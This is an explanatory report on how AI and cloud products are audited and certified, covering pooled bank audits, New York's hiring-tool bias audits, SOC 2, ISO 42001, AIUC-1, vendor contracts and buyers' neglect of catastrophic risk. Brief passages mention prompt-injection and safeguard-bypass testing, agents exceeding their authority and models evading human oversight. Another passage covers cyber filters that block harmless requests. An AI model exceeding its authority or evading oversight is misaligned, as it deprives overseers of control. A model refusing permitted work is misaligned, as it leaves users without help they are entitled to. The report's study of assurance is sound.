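Several years ago, European banks and insurers found a way to share the cost of auditing a cloud computing provider. A bank that keeps its records on Amazon's or Google's computers has to satisfy regulators that they are secure. If every bank sent its own auditors, the providers would face hundreds of similar visits and each bank would pay for a full audit.

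The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) is a non-profit association of regulated financial firms that audit cloud providers together. It had 39 members in 2021, according to Urbas (2021), who worked for Google Cloud, one of the audited companies. The members agree on the scope and method and share the work and costs. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, which introduces a discussion with members from Commerzbank, says this also gives each provider one consistent set of questions.

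For its 2024 audit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of security measures. Auditors had more access to the supplier's operations than customers normally get. According to AWS News' *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025), they did fieldwork at one location in Europe and one in North America, and examined data protection, access controls, incident response and the ability to keep running after a failure.

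Outsiders can't learn much from the audit, however. According to a slide from the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, members may share the method with others but not the results for a particular provider. The cloud companies waive parts of their confidentiality agreements only so that members can work together. AWS (2025) announced that it had "successfully completed" the audit, which means only that the audit took place and AWS cooperated.

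Secrecy and regulation together make the pool stable. Regulated firms must be able to show that they have checked their important suppliers, so a bank outside the pool can't satisfy its supervisor by hearing that other banks were happy with AWS. The group's rules also limit membership to firms with this duty. In the example of the 40 buyers, companies left the pool because they could get the benefit for free, but a bank can get it only by joining or doing its own audit.

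European rules encourage pooled audits. *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision, shows that industry groups asked for more guidance on pooled audits when the EBA was drafting its rules on cloud computing. Firms can also use pooled audits to meet their duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' technology risks that has applied across the sector since January 2025.

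Commercial firms have also run shared assessments of suppliers. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, developed the Cloud Pooled Audit Group in 2019 and audited a large cloud provider for London banks, according to *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit* in the Journal of Cyber Policy. In the United States, several large banks founded TruSight, a company that assessed a supplier once and supplied the result to many customers. The banks later sold it to S&P Global, a general information business.

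A pool like this could test AI suppliers, but only on questions its members share. Every bank wants to know whether a provider's staff can read customer data, but whether an assistant explains one bank's mortgage terms correctly matters only to that bank. In the Epic results, the same model performed differently at each hospital, which suggests that a shared test of accuracy could mislead.

### New York's law on hiring tools

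Michigan, the Dutch ministry and the European banks all wanted to find problems, whereas New York City has tried to make buyers look for problems they might prefer not to find.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Since July 2023, employers that use such software for hiring or promotion decisions have had to get an independent audit of it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in a company that builds, sells or uses it.

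The main result of an audit is a set of impact ratios. Suppose the software passes 60 of 150 male applicants (40 per cent) and 60 of 200 female applicants (30 per cent). The women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

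Few employers have published audits or notices about their AI hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites for audits and notices in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. About 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

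The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's decision. Two employers with the same software could have different duties, depending on how they say they use it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

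Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad result quiet. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. It may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

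The authorities did little to change this calculation. The city's consumer protection department waited for complaints, although applicants rarely know that software has assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells the audits that the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

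### What the published bias audits contain

The audits that employers published are also weak. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 44 reports they could find up to November 2024, which contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. One employer might advance the top half of applicants and another only the top tenth, so the combined ratio may not reflect what happens at either. An employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use artificial test data when there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, which will show almost no bias however biased the tool is.

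Missing information is a larger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8, though they call that assumption unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent, still large enough to change what many of the reports appear to show.

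Some auditors also had trouble getting information from the companies that made the tools. Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to its inner workings or training data. The employer's duty to pay for an audit doesn't give it the power to make the supplier share them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle how an auditor should get access, or whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

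In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. If ten audits each contain 20 ratios and five of the audits contain one low ratio, half of the audits have a low ratio but only 2.5 per cent of the ratios are low. The larger, later collection may also differ from the early one. Some employers do publish unfavourable figures, so the pressure to hide them isn't overwhelming.

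One auditor gave each tool a "pass" or "fail" on several standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which the auditor had recorded a fail. Its clients' tools may all have been good, clients with failing tools may have kept their reports private, or the auditor may have been lenient. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

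### Which results reach the public

Michigan published an embarrassing result about a product that its own hospitals had bought, but the result reflected mainly on the seller, Epic. Many New York employers published nothing, and there an applicant could use a result to sue the employer that paid for the test. Buyers are more likely to want an accurate test when the findings give them a claim against the seller than when the findings expose them to claims from others.

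Academic journals tend to favour surprising results, so published hospital tests may make products look worse than they usually are. Suppose 200 hospitals test a model and it fails at 20 of them. If journals publish ten of the failures and ten of the 180 successes, the model will appear to fail half the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent. New York's employers tend to publish favourable audits, which probably makes hiring tools look fairer than they are. The Dutch assessments do not follow either pattern, because the government published its findings when they were bad and again when they had improved.

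A published test can show that a product failed, or met its seller's claim, in a particular place. Several tests of the same product, like those of the first Epic model, can show that the seller's figure was too high for most of the hospitals studied. But a count of published failures can't show how often purchased AI products fail, or whether buyers' tests are generally stricter than sellers'.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every hiring audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. At present an employer can replace last year's report with this year's at the same web address, which removes the earlier figures. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, only 13 of which were followed by a 2024 report. A public register would show which employers had stopped reporting, but it would omit employers that had decided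 from the start that the law didn't cover their software.

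## Assessments that buyers demand and sellers pay for

New York's employers pay for bias audits because a law requires them. Most companies that buy AI don't have to, and it costs them less to ask the supplier for evidence than to produce it themselves. The health insurer's purchasing staff might refuse to sign until the assistant's supplier sends a recognised certificate. The supplier would then choose and pay an auditor, and attach the certificate to its later bids as well.

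### From questionnaire to certificate

A buyer's cheapest option is a security questionnaire, which its security staff send to a supplier before approving a purchase. They might ask who can read users' chats and how long the supplier keeps them. The supplier's own staff write the answers, so the questionnaire is not an independent assessment unless the buyer checks them. RockCyber, a consultancy, describes as an illustration a supplier that replies with a policy document, a model card and a line about taking AI safety seriously, but it doesn't count how often this happens.

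Answering many questionnaires is also expensive. If a supplier has 200 business customers that each send one questionnaire a year, and its staff spend 25 hours on each, the total is 5,000 hours, or nearly three people's full-time work. A single report covering the common questions saves most of that time, which is why suppliers commission SOC 2 reports.

To get a SOC 2 report, a supplier describes its system and the controls that protect customers' data, such as a rule that only four named engineers can open customers' records, and hires an accounting firm to examine them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, sets the criteria. The supplier decides which of its services the report covers and whether to include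 optional topics, such as privacy, in addition to security.

The auditor may confirm that only the four engineers opened the records, but usually does not check whether the assistant gives the right answer about physiotherapy. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, a marketing page from an accounting firm, also says that these reports do not validate a model's accuracy or its freedom from bias.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses its risks. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. A certification body first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then examines how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The company being certified chooses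 and pays the certification body. The audit covers procedures, so a supplier with excellent procedures could still sell a poor assistant.

The US government uses a similar arrangement for cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A cloud company that wants to sell to federal agencies traditionally pays an accredited assessor to test its security against a government list of requirements and try to break in. An agency official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the assessment. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, began an overhaul in 2025 that relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP covers the security of government data, so a benefits agency would still need its own tests of whether a model answers claimants correctly.

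| Instrument | What it covers | Who assesses | Who pays | Who oversees the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Whatever the buyer asks | Seller's own staff | Each side pays its own staff | Nobody |
| SOC 2 report | Controls that protect customers' data | Accounting firm chosen by the seller | Seller | Accounting profession |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body chosen by the seller | Seller | Accreditation body |
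| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular AI agent | AIUC, and an auditor chosen by the seller | Seller | AIUC |
| FedRAMP authorisation | Security of a cloud service | Accredited assessor chosen by the seller | Seller | Accreditation body and federal reviewers |

### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is the newest of these assessments and comes closest to testing what an AI product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

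Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against the AIUC-1 standard. Its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the seller's policies and safeguards, then help the seller close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with hostile prompts and checks for invented facts, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Fin, which sells AI agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

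Helping the seller before the test improves the product, but the insurer can't learn from the certificate how many problems AIUC found at the start. The Georgia peanut plant was also at its cleanest for the annual inspection. Software repairs should last longer than a cleaning, though, at least until the next update, and the quarterly tests should catch some of the problems that return.

Security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which agent to get certified. A seller might supply an insurer with one agent that answers coverage questions and another that approves claims, get only the first certified, and advertise itself as certified. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to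 ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

Zeltser warns that documents alone can be enough to satisfy controls in areas that depend on judgement, such as safety and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two society controls, on cyberattacks and on catastrophic misuse, that call for the seller to "implement or document" guardrails.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the certified agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings paid for by the issuer, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models could power some of the agents AIUC certifies.

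AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on their own insurance if certified agents failed. That is a serious argument, but the strength of the incentive depends on how likely a claim is and how much of it AIUC itself would pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak agent's certificate and insurance would bring AIUC $60,000, and that approving it adds a 2 per cent chance of a $2 million claim. The expected cost is $40,000, so AIUC does better by approving the agent. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is $100,000 and AIUC should refuse. AIUC would expect to lose less by approving weak agents if it passed most of the risk to other insurers or if the policy stopped at $500,000.

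The insurance could also give buyers better information than the certificate. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that audit results affect both the price of cover and whether a company can get it. Two suppliers may hold identical certificates, but if one pays three times as much for the same cover, a buyer would want to know why. The buyer could ask both suppliers for their premiums.

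Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars. American car insurers fund one such body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so a carmaker can't withhold its funding. Under AIUC-1, however, the company whose agent is being tested pays for the assessment.

### How auditors advertise their reports

Auditors' marketing shows that they expect sellers to pay. Sensiba tells companies that its AI reports will "Shorten sales cycles" by giving their customers' purchasing teams audit-ready evidence. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* lists companies preparing to sell AI products first among the cases where PwC's assurance adds value. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* invites organisations to certify their agents "for enterprise trust". These pages show what the firms offer, but they don't show that a certificate speeds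 up a sale or that the auditors do poor work.

Sensiba sells an agreed-upon procedures report, in which the client decides what the accountants check and the accountants report the facts they find without giving an overall opinion. The supplier could ask them to recalculate the assistant's accuracy on 200 questions from the supplier's own test set. A report confirming the advertised 94 per cent would be true, but the insurer would still need to know whether the 200 questions resembled the ones its members ask.

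The same report could be very useful if the insurer wrote the instructions, because the accountants would then investigate the insurer's questions. In this kind of engagement, what the accountants check may matter more than who pays them.

### What the contracts allow

An insurer that wants more than a certificate has to look at its contracts. It usually has one with the integrator, which has another with the developer. Large customers can negotiate, starting from the developers' published terms.

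OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement lets a customer request the latest reports from OpenAI's independent security audits once a year. The reports are confidential, and a customer may show them to employees and contractors who need them, but not to its own customers without OpenAI's consent. The integrator could therefore share the reports with a testing firm it had hired, but would need consent to give them to the insurer. Anthropic also offers SOC 2 Type II reports and other documents to customers' security and purchasing teams.

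Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* gives customers a general right to send in their own auditors. Both incorporate a separate agreement on personal data, and European law requires a company that processes such data for a customer to allow audits of that work. Such an audit might show where a developer keeps members' chats, but not how often the model describes a benefit that doesn't exist.

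Some software companies forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed the database company Oracle in the 1980s. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists benchmarking among its restrictions, so the integrator can ask the model 500 coverage questions and grade the answers.

OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures. A tester who tries to trick the assistant into ignoring its safeguards comes close to breaking this rule, although under Singapore's testing guidelines deployers should check for vulnerability to such attacks. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks the agreement, and a customer that breaks this rule also loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. An integrator should get written permission before running such tests.

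A publicity clause could also discourage buyers from publishing what they find. Under it, neither OpenAI nor its customer may make public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. A hospital that wanted to publish a study like Michigan's on a model bought from OpenAI would need to consider whether naming OpenAI would break the clause.

Test results can also become outdated with little warning. OpenAI promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI might not have to give notice of a new model that does everything the old one did but misreads more policy documents. GSA's clause is much stronger on this point, requiring 30 days' notice of a planned change of model.

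Both developers leave customers to check the answers. OpenAI warrants that its service will materially match its documentation, but does not promise accurate output. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Both generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose wrong answers from the assistant cost the insurer $3 million, and the integrator had paid the developer $200,000 in model fees that year. The integrator could normally recover at most $200,000 from the developer, and only if it showed that the developer had broken its promises. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, indicates that the 12-month limit was still there in May 2026.

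Indemnities are promises to cover claims by third parties, and developers' indemnities mostly concern copyright and other intellectual property. If a publisher sued over text that the assistant had produced, the developer might pay for the defence, but the exceptions are wide. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the indemnity for API output does not apply if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with someone else's technology, as integrators do. If a member sued OpenAI because the assistant had misled her about an operation, OpenAI's terms would require the integrator to cover the claim, since it concerned the integrator's own application.

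Liability limits seem to be normal across the industry. According to a summary on the State of AI site, the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors limit their liability and 33 per cent offer an intellectual property indemnity. The summary gives a limit for Anthropic that doesn't match Anthropic's commercial terms, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

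The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that auditors confirm that a company buying AI doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, that its contracts contain audit requirements for vendors, and that the people who manage an AI system can't control its assessment. A company that had simply accepted a developer's standard terms would have little evidence to show these auditors.

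### What buyers say they want

Fathom, an American group that promotes independent verification bodies, published two articles based on interviews with people who buy, use or test AI. One of them, *The Missing Layer*, quotes Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the National Association of Realtors. When a vendor claims independent validation, he first asks "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?" If the vendor paid for a badge from a firm that rubber-stamped a limited demonstration, he considers the badge marketing. He also objects when vendors rely on the reputation of the model their product is built on. He compares this to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable, even if its steering wheel is faulty.

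Garland would ask vendors whether they are willing to underwrite the risk that their validated systems fail. The large developers' published terms suggest that most would say no. But a developer may set a small limit on its liability only because it can't see what thousands of customers do with its model. Fathom makes a similar point in the developers' defence.

Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, is more selective. He says that hiring outside auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost a standard for high-risk decisions. Mount Sinai also uses a second model to grade outputs, measures error rates and has staff sign off the results. Similarly, the insurer accepts a certificate for an internal memo tool but pays for a test of the assistant that talks to members.

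The testers in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* doubt that buyers can judge the evidence they receive. Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, feels sorry for clients because they can't tell which firms can do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing firm Humane Intelligence, says she always has to work with the client to define a good result. When the client is the seller, it therefore helps set the standard it has to meet.

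Patrick Sullivan, of the audit firm A-LIGN, thinks people will always perceive a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business". He recommends accreditation, in which another body checks the auditors. Partnership on AI proposes professional associations with similar powers, including investigating complaints and removing members who break the rules. These measures should help buyers avoid incompetent firms. They are less certain to stop leniency, because accreditation bodies generally charge the auditors they accredit, and Gujarat's state-certified pollution auditors passed plants that exceeded pollution limits.

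Fathom's two articles quote only six people by name, and Fathom chose them. Two of the three testers run their own firms, and all three would benefit from a larger market. The interviews are good evidence that some experienced buyers distrust certificates that sellers pay for, but they can't show how common that distrust is.

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that demand for independent assurance doesn't reflect its value. Organisations seek it because of regulation, liability or what their customers expect. Partnership on AI reports that 52 per cent of attendees at a related workshop in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked how to raise demand, 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation, and 41 per cent chose registers of AI uses and incident reporting. However, some attendees were assurance specialists, who would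 benefit from more demand, and nobody has measured how much assurance buyers ought to want.

The reasons Partnership on AI gives include companies' fear of exposing proprietary systems to outsiders and their limited knowledge of the risks. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, cites another reason from the same report, that developers have their own testing teams and may see less need for outsiders. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells insurance against AI failures and would gain customers if companies worried more about such failures.

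Assurers also told Partnership on AI that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least. This makes sense if many clients want a document for a purchasing decision, because that decision has been made by then. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a report by a forum of British regulators, similarly found that many assurance providers named reputation as their customers' main reason for seeking assurance, although international regulation was becoming more important.

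A January 2026 study by Imperial College London found that British defence and security agencies seek assurance partly to check AI providers' claims, and hire outsiders because they lack skilled staff and want independent tests. Confusion about what assurance firms offer, slow purchasing and a shortage of money hold them back. An agency whose operations depend on an AI system has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment, but it may still end up relying on the seller's certificate if it lacks the staff or budget for a test.

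### One certificate, many customers

When the seller pays for a test, buyers don't have to fund it together. If 40 companies tried to share the cost, each might wait for the others to pay, and the test might never happen. Seller payment also gives a clinic with ten employees the same certificate as a national bank. If each had to commission its own test, the clinic would probably go without one.

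The seller can also give an assessor much more access than a customer has. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard requires auditors to examine production code, configuration and logs. For example, the assistant might show one member another member's file only when both write within the same second. A tester asking it 500 questions one at a time would never see this, but an engineer reading the logs might.

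Buyers can influence a standard without paying for each audit. Sensiba says a consortium of more than 250 security chiefs from large companies backs AIUC-1. If they insisted on a definition of "agent" that covered everything a supplier sells, every later buyer would benefit. Their backing is less useful if they only let their names be listed.

These advantages come with a risk of leniency. The best available measure of it comes from the factory audits, which recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier paid. There seems to be no comparable figure for SOC 2 reports or AI certificates. The bias could be larger for these, since an AI seller usually picks the auditor as well as paying. Zeltser says that audit firms competing for repeat business have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports by promising "fast and easy" audits.

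An honest but narrow audit could mislead the insurer more than a broader, slightly lenient one. Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws, 50 in answering coverage questions and 50 in opening claims. An audit of both functions that missed 8 per cent of the flaws would leave 8 unreported, while a perfect audit of coverage questions alone would leave 50.

FedRAMP reduces both problems even though the seller still pays. The government writes the security requirements, a separate body accredits the assessors, and an official who reads the results is responsible for accepting the risk. A single insurer can't build such a system, but a group of insurers could agree on a scope and a list of acceptable auditors, and refuse certificates from other auditors. Suppliers would still pay, but would find it harder to choose a lenient auditor or leave the claims function out of the audit.

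Unlike an auditor hired by the supplier, the insurer also has a claims department that knows its policies. It could accept the supplier's certificate for data security, where the auditor has better access, and have its own staff mark the assistant's answers about coverage. The marking would take them a few days, and they could repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

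## Why buyers test for reliability and liability before catastrophic harm

The insurer's claims staff check the assistant's answers for the errors that worry the insurer. The company that trained the underlying model worries about a much wider range of risks and publishes many of its test results. Comparing its list of risks with lists written for buyers shows what the buyers leave out.

### A developer's list and two buyers' lists

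Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Two sources show what buyers look for. TechTarget gives purchasing managers a list of weaknesses that testers should try to exploit before a company buys an AI product. Schellman lists the main technical tests for AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

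| Risk | TechTarget's list of weaknesses | Tests Schellman names for AIUC-1 | Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that hijack the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of private data | Yes | Yes | No section of its own |
| Invented facts | Only as "overreliance" on answers | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | In separate questions for the supplier | No | Yes |
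| Help with chemical or biological weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Automating AI research | No | No | Yes |
| Evading human oversight | No | No | Yes |

The lists agree on the risks in the top half of the table, which could hurt the buyer directly, but differ on those in the bottom half. AIUC-1 also includes a test for "harmful outputs", which might contain a request for help with a weapon. Such a request would show whether the agent refuses, but not how the model could help someone who got past the refusal.

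Anthropic also gives much more space to dangerous capabilities than to factual errors. Its chapters on weapons, automated AI research and cyberattacks run to about 45 pages, and its chapter on whether the model behaves as intended adds almost 50. The section on factual errors takes up a page or two. Another 40 pages cover how well the model does office, legal, medical and programming work, which would interest a buyer, but none of the tests uses the buyer's own documents.

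AIUC-1's two controls on harm to society add little testing because a seller may be able to satisfy both with documents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists a total of 49 controls in the January 2026 version.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors also start from the customer's own use. Auditors check whether the customer regularly has testers attack its system with hostile inputs, using scenarios "specific to their AI applications and business context". A bank, for example, would test whether a forged invoice could trick its payments agent, but would have no reason to test whether the model could help somebody attack a water company.

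### What a catastrophe costs the buyer

Suppose a widely used model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 billion. The expected cost to society, the harm multiplied by its probability, is $500,000 a year.

Now take a company that uses the model and has $200 million in assets. Even if a court held it responsible for the whole catastrophe, it could lose only what it has. Its expected cost is therefore $200 million divided by 100,000, or $2,000 a year. In general, a company's expected cost is

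p × min(H, A),

where p is the yearly probability, H is the harm and A is the company's assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have.

The same company also loses $500,000 a year through the model's routine errors, such as paying claims it should have refused. Testing the model and fixing the problems found could halve either risk.

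| | Cost to society per year | Cost to the buyer per year | Value of halving it to society | Value of halving it to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | $500,000 | $2,000 | $250,000 | $1,000 |
| Routine errors | $500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Society should be equally willing to pay for the two tests. If each costs $100,000, the buyer will order the test for routine errors but not the one for catastrophic harm, even if it fully understands the danger.

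The probability of the catastrophe is the least certain number here, but it would have to be very wrong to change the buyer's choice. A buyer that cared only about its own losses would rank the two risks equally only if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 400 a year. At that probability, society's expected cost would be $125 million a year, yet the buyer would still have no preference between the two tests.

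The buyer's assets matter more. A company with $20 billion in assets would have an expected cost of $200,000, and halving the risk would save it $100,000, so the test might barely be worth buying. If this explanation is right, the largest companies should be the first to ask about catastrophic risk.

Even the $1,000 is a high estimate, because it assumes that the buyer would be held responsible. If an attacker used their own subscription, a victim would have little reason to sue an insurer for using the same model.

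A catastrophe could also hurt buyers indirectly. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the whole nuclear industry, including its safer companies. If a government withdrew the model after a catastrophe, the insurer might spend $5 million replacing its assistant. At a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, this adds only $50 a year to the insurer's expected cost.

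### The danger comes from other customers

A buyer can protect itself from a bad assistant by refusing to buy it, but that won't protect anyone from a model that helps people build weapons, because the developer will still sell it to others. If one of 10,000 corporate customers drops out, the developer loses a tiny part of its revenue and attackers can still use the model.

If 4,000 buyers together refused to renew until the developer commissioned a thorough test, it would probably commission one. But each company would have to give up a useful product to protect strangers while the others kept using it. This problem is harder to solve than free-riding on an ordinary test, where each company gets something useful for its share of the cost.

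This explanation can be tested. If it is right, buyers will ignore dangers that exist whether or not they buy, such as a model's help with biological weapons, and ask about dangers the product brings into their own organization. Cyber ability falls into both groups, because an agent that can break into computers might do so on its owner's network as well as elsewhere.

TechTarget advises buyers to ask whether a model can find vulnerabilities on its own, chain them together across systems and make changes without meaningful human review. Buyers are meant to use the answers to decide where to run the product, for instance in a sealed test environment or on the live network. The advice fits the prediction well because most of the questions concern the buyer's own exposure, though one concerns the risk to others if outputs that help defenders could also help attackers.

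Some safeguards that protect outsiders count against a product in a buyer's test. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber filters will block some harmless requests because it wants a wide safety margin, and that they are more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. A bank's security team rehearsing an attack on its own network could record these refusals as failures. If the bank then chose a less cautious model, its testing would have rewarded weaker safeguards.

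### Access, expertise and clearance

Buyers might leave out dangerous-capability tests because they can't run them. The insurer can buy Fable 5.1 but can't remove its safeguards to see what it would do without them. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI would similarly limit advanced cybersecurity work with its Astra model to a group of testers at first, then widen access for defenders. The federal cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is secret, so a company without security clearance can't measure a model against it.

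Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because many of the results are free. The insurer could spend an afternoon reading Anthropic's card and learn that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Few buyers seem to read such documents. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that purchasing staff rarely ask for model cards, mostly because they don't know how to interpret them. It also found that suppliers disclose too little, and that buyers lack the bargaining power or technical knowledge to insist on more. These findings are the informed opinions of suppliers, buyers, lawyers and consultants at a half-day workshop, and don't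 measure how common these problems are.

Buyers who lack the knowledge to read a card miss its information on reliability as well as on weapons. This lack of knowledge can explain why buyers test too little in general, but not why the buyers who do test, and write detailed checklists, choose the topics they do.

techUK found a more basic obstacle as well. Suppliers regularly switch on AI features inside products that a customer already has under contract, sometimes without telling the customer. A company can't test for anything in a system that it doesn't know it is using.

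### The buyer is the one who gets sued

Most of the risks on buyers' lists can lead to a claim against the buyer. The deployers Fathom interviewed expect an injured customer to sue the company whose name is on the product, not the one that trained the model. Raconteur, a British business publication, warns that buyers remain responsible even if the UK's AI Security Institute has tested the model. It compares the institute to a body that sets safety standards for power tools. The owner of an approved drill is still responsible if he drills into a live cable.

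Buyers' contracts reflect the same concerns. According to Armilla's *Covering AI*, large companies increasingly require their AI suppliers to carry insurance, and the clauses name bias and discrimination, copyright infringement, regulatory breaches, and system failures or harmful outputs. In each case, the person or company harmed can identify the product responsible and the company that used it. Armilla would benefit from this trend, but its list matches what buyers say elsewhere.

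Legislators have also given buyers and developers different duties. According to TechTarget, a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 requires developers of automated decision systems to give the companies using them documents on intended uses, training data and known limitations. California's SB 53 covers the most capable models and places its duties on large developers, who must publish a safety framework. A purchasing department that bases its checklist on the laws that apply to its own company will include discrimination but not weapons.

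The risk of lawsuits helps explain what buyers test for, but it is a weaker explanation for why they leave out catastrophic harm. A buyer could still add a question about weapons if it saw some advantage in asking. A better explanation is that the answer has little value to the buyer, and even less because refusing to buy the model doesn't remove the danger.

The narrow scope of buyers' tests could also be a sensible division of labour, since an insurer knows its own policies and the AI Security Institute knows how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Forty insurers each hiring biologists to study the same model would waste a lot of money. But this division works only if someone with enough access does the wider testing and can stop a dangerous release. The American and British institutes depend on developers' cooperation, so a buyer who assumes the government has tested a model may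 be wrong.
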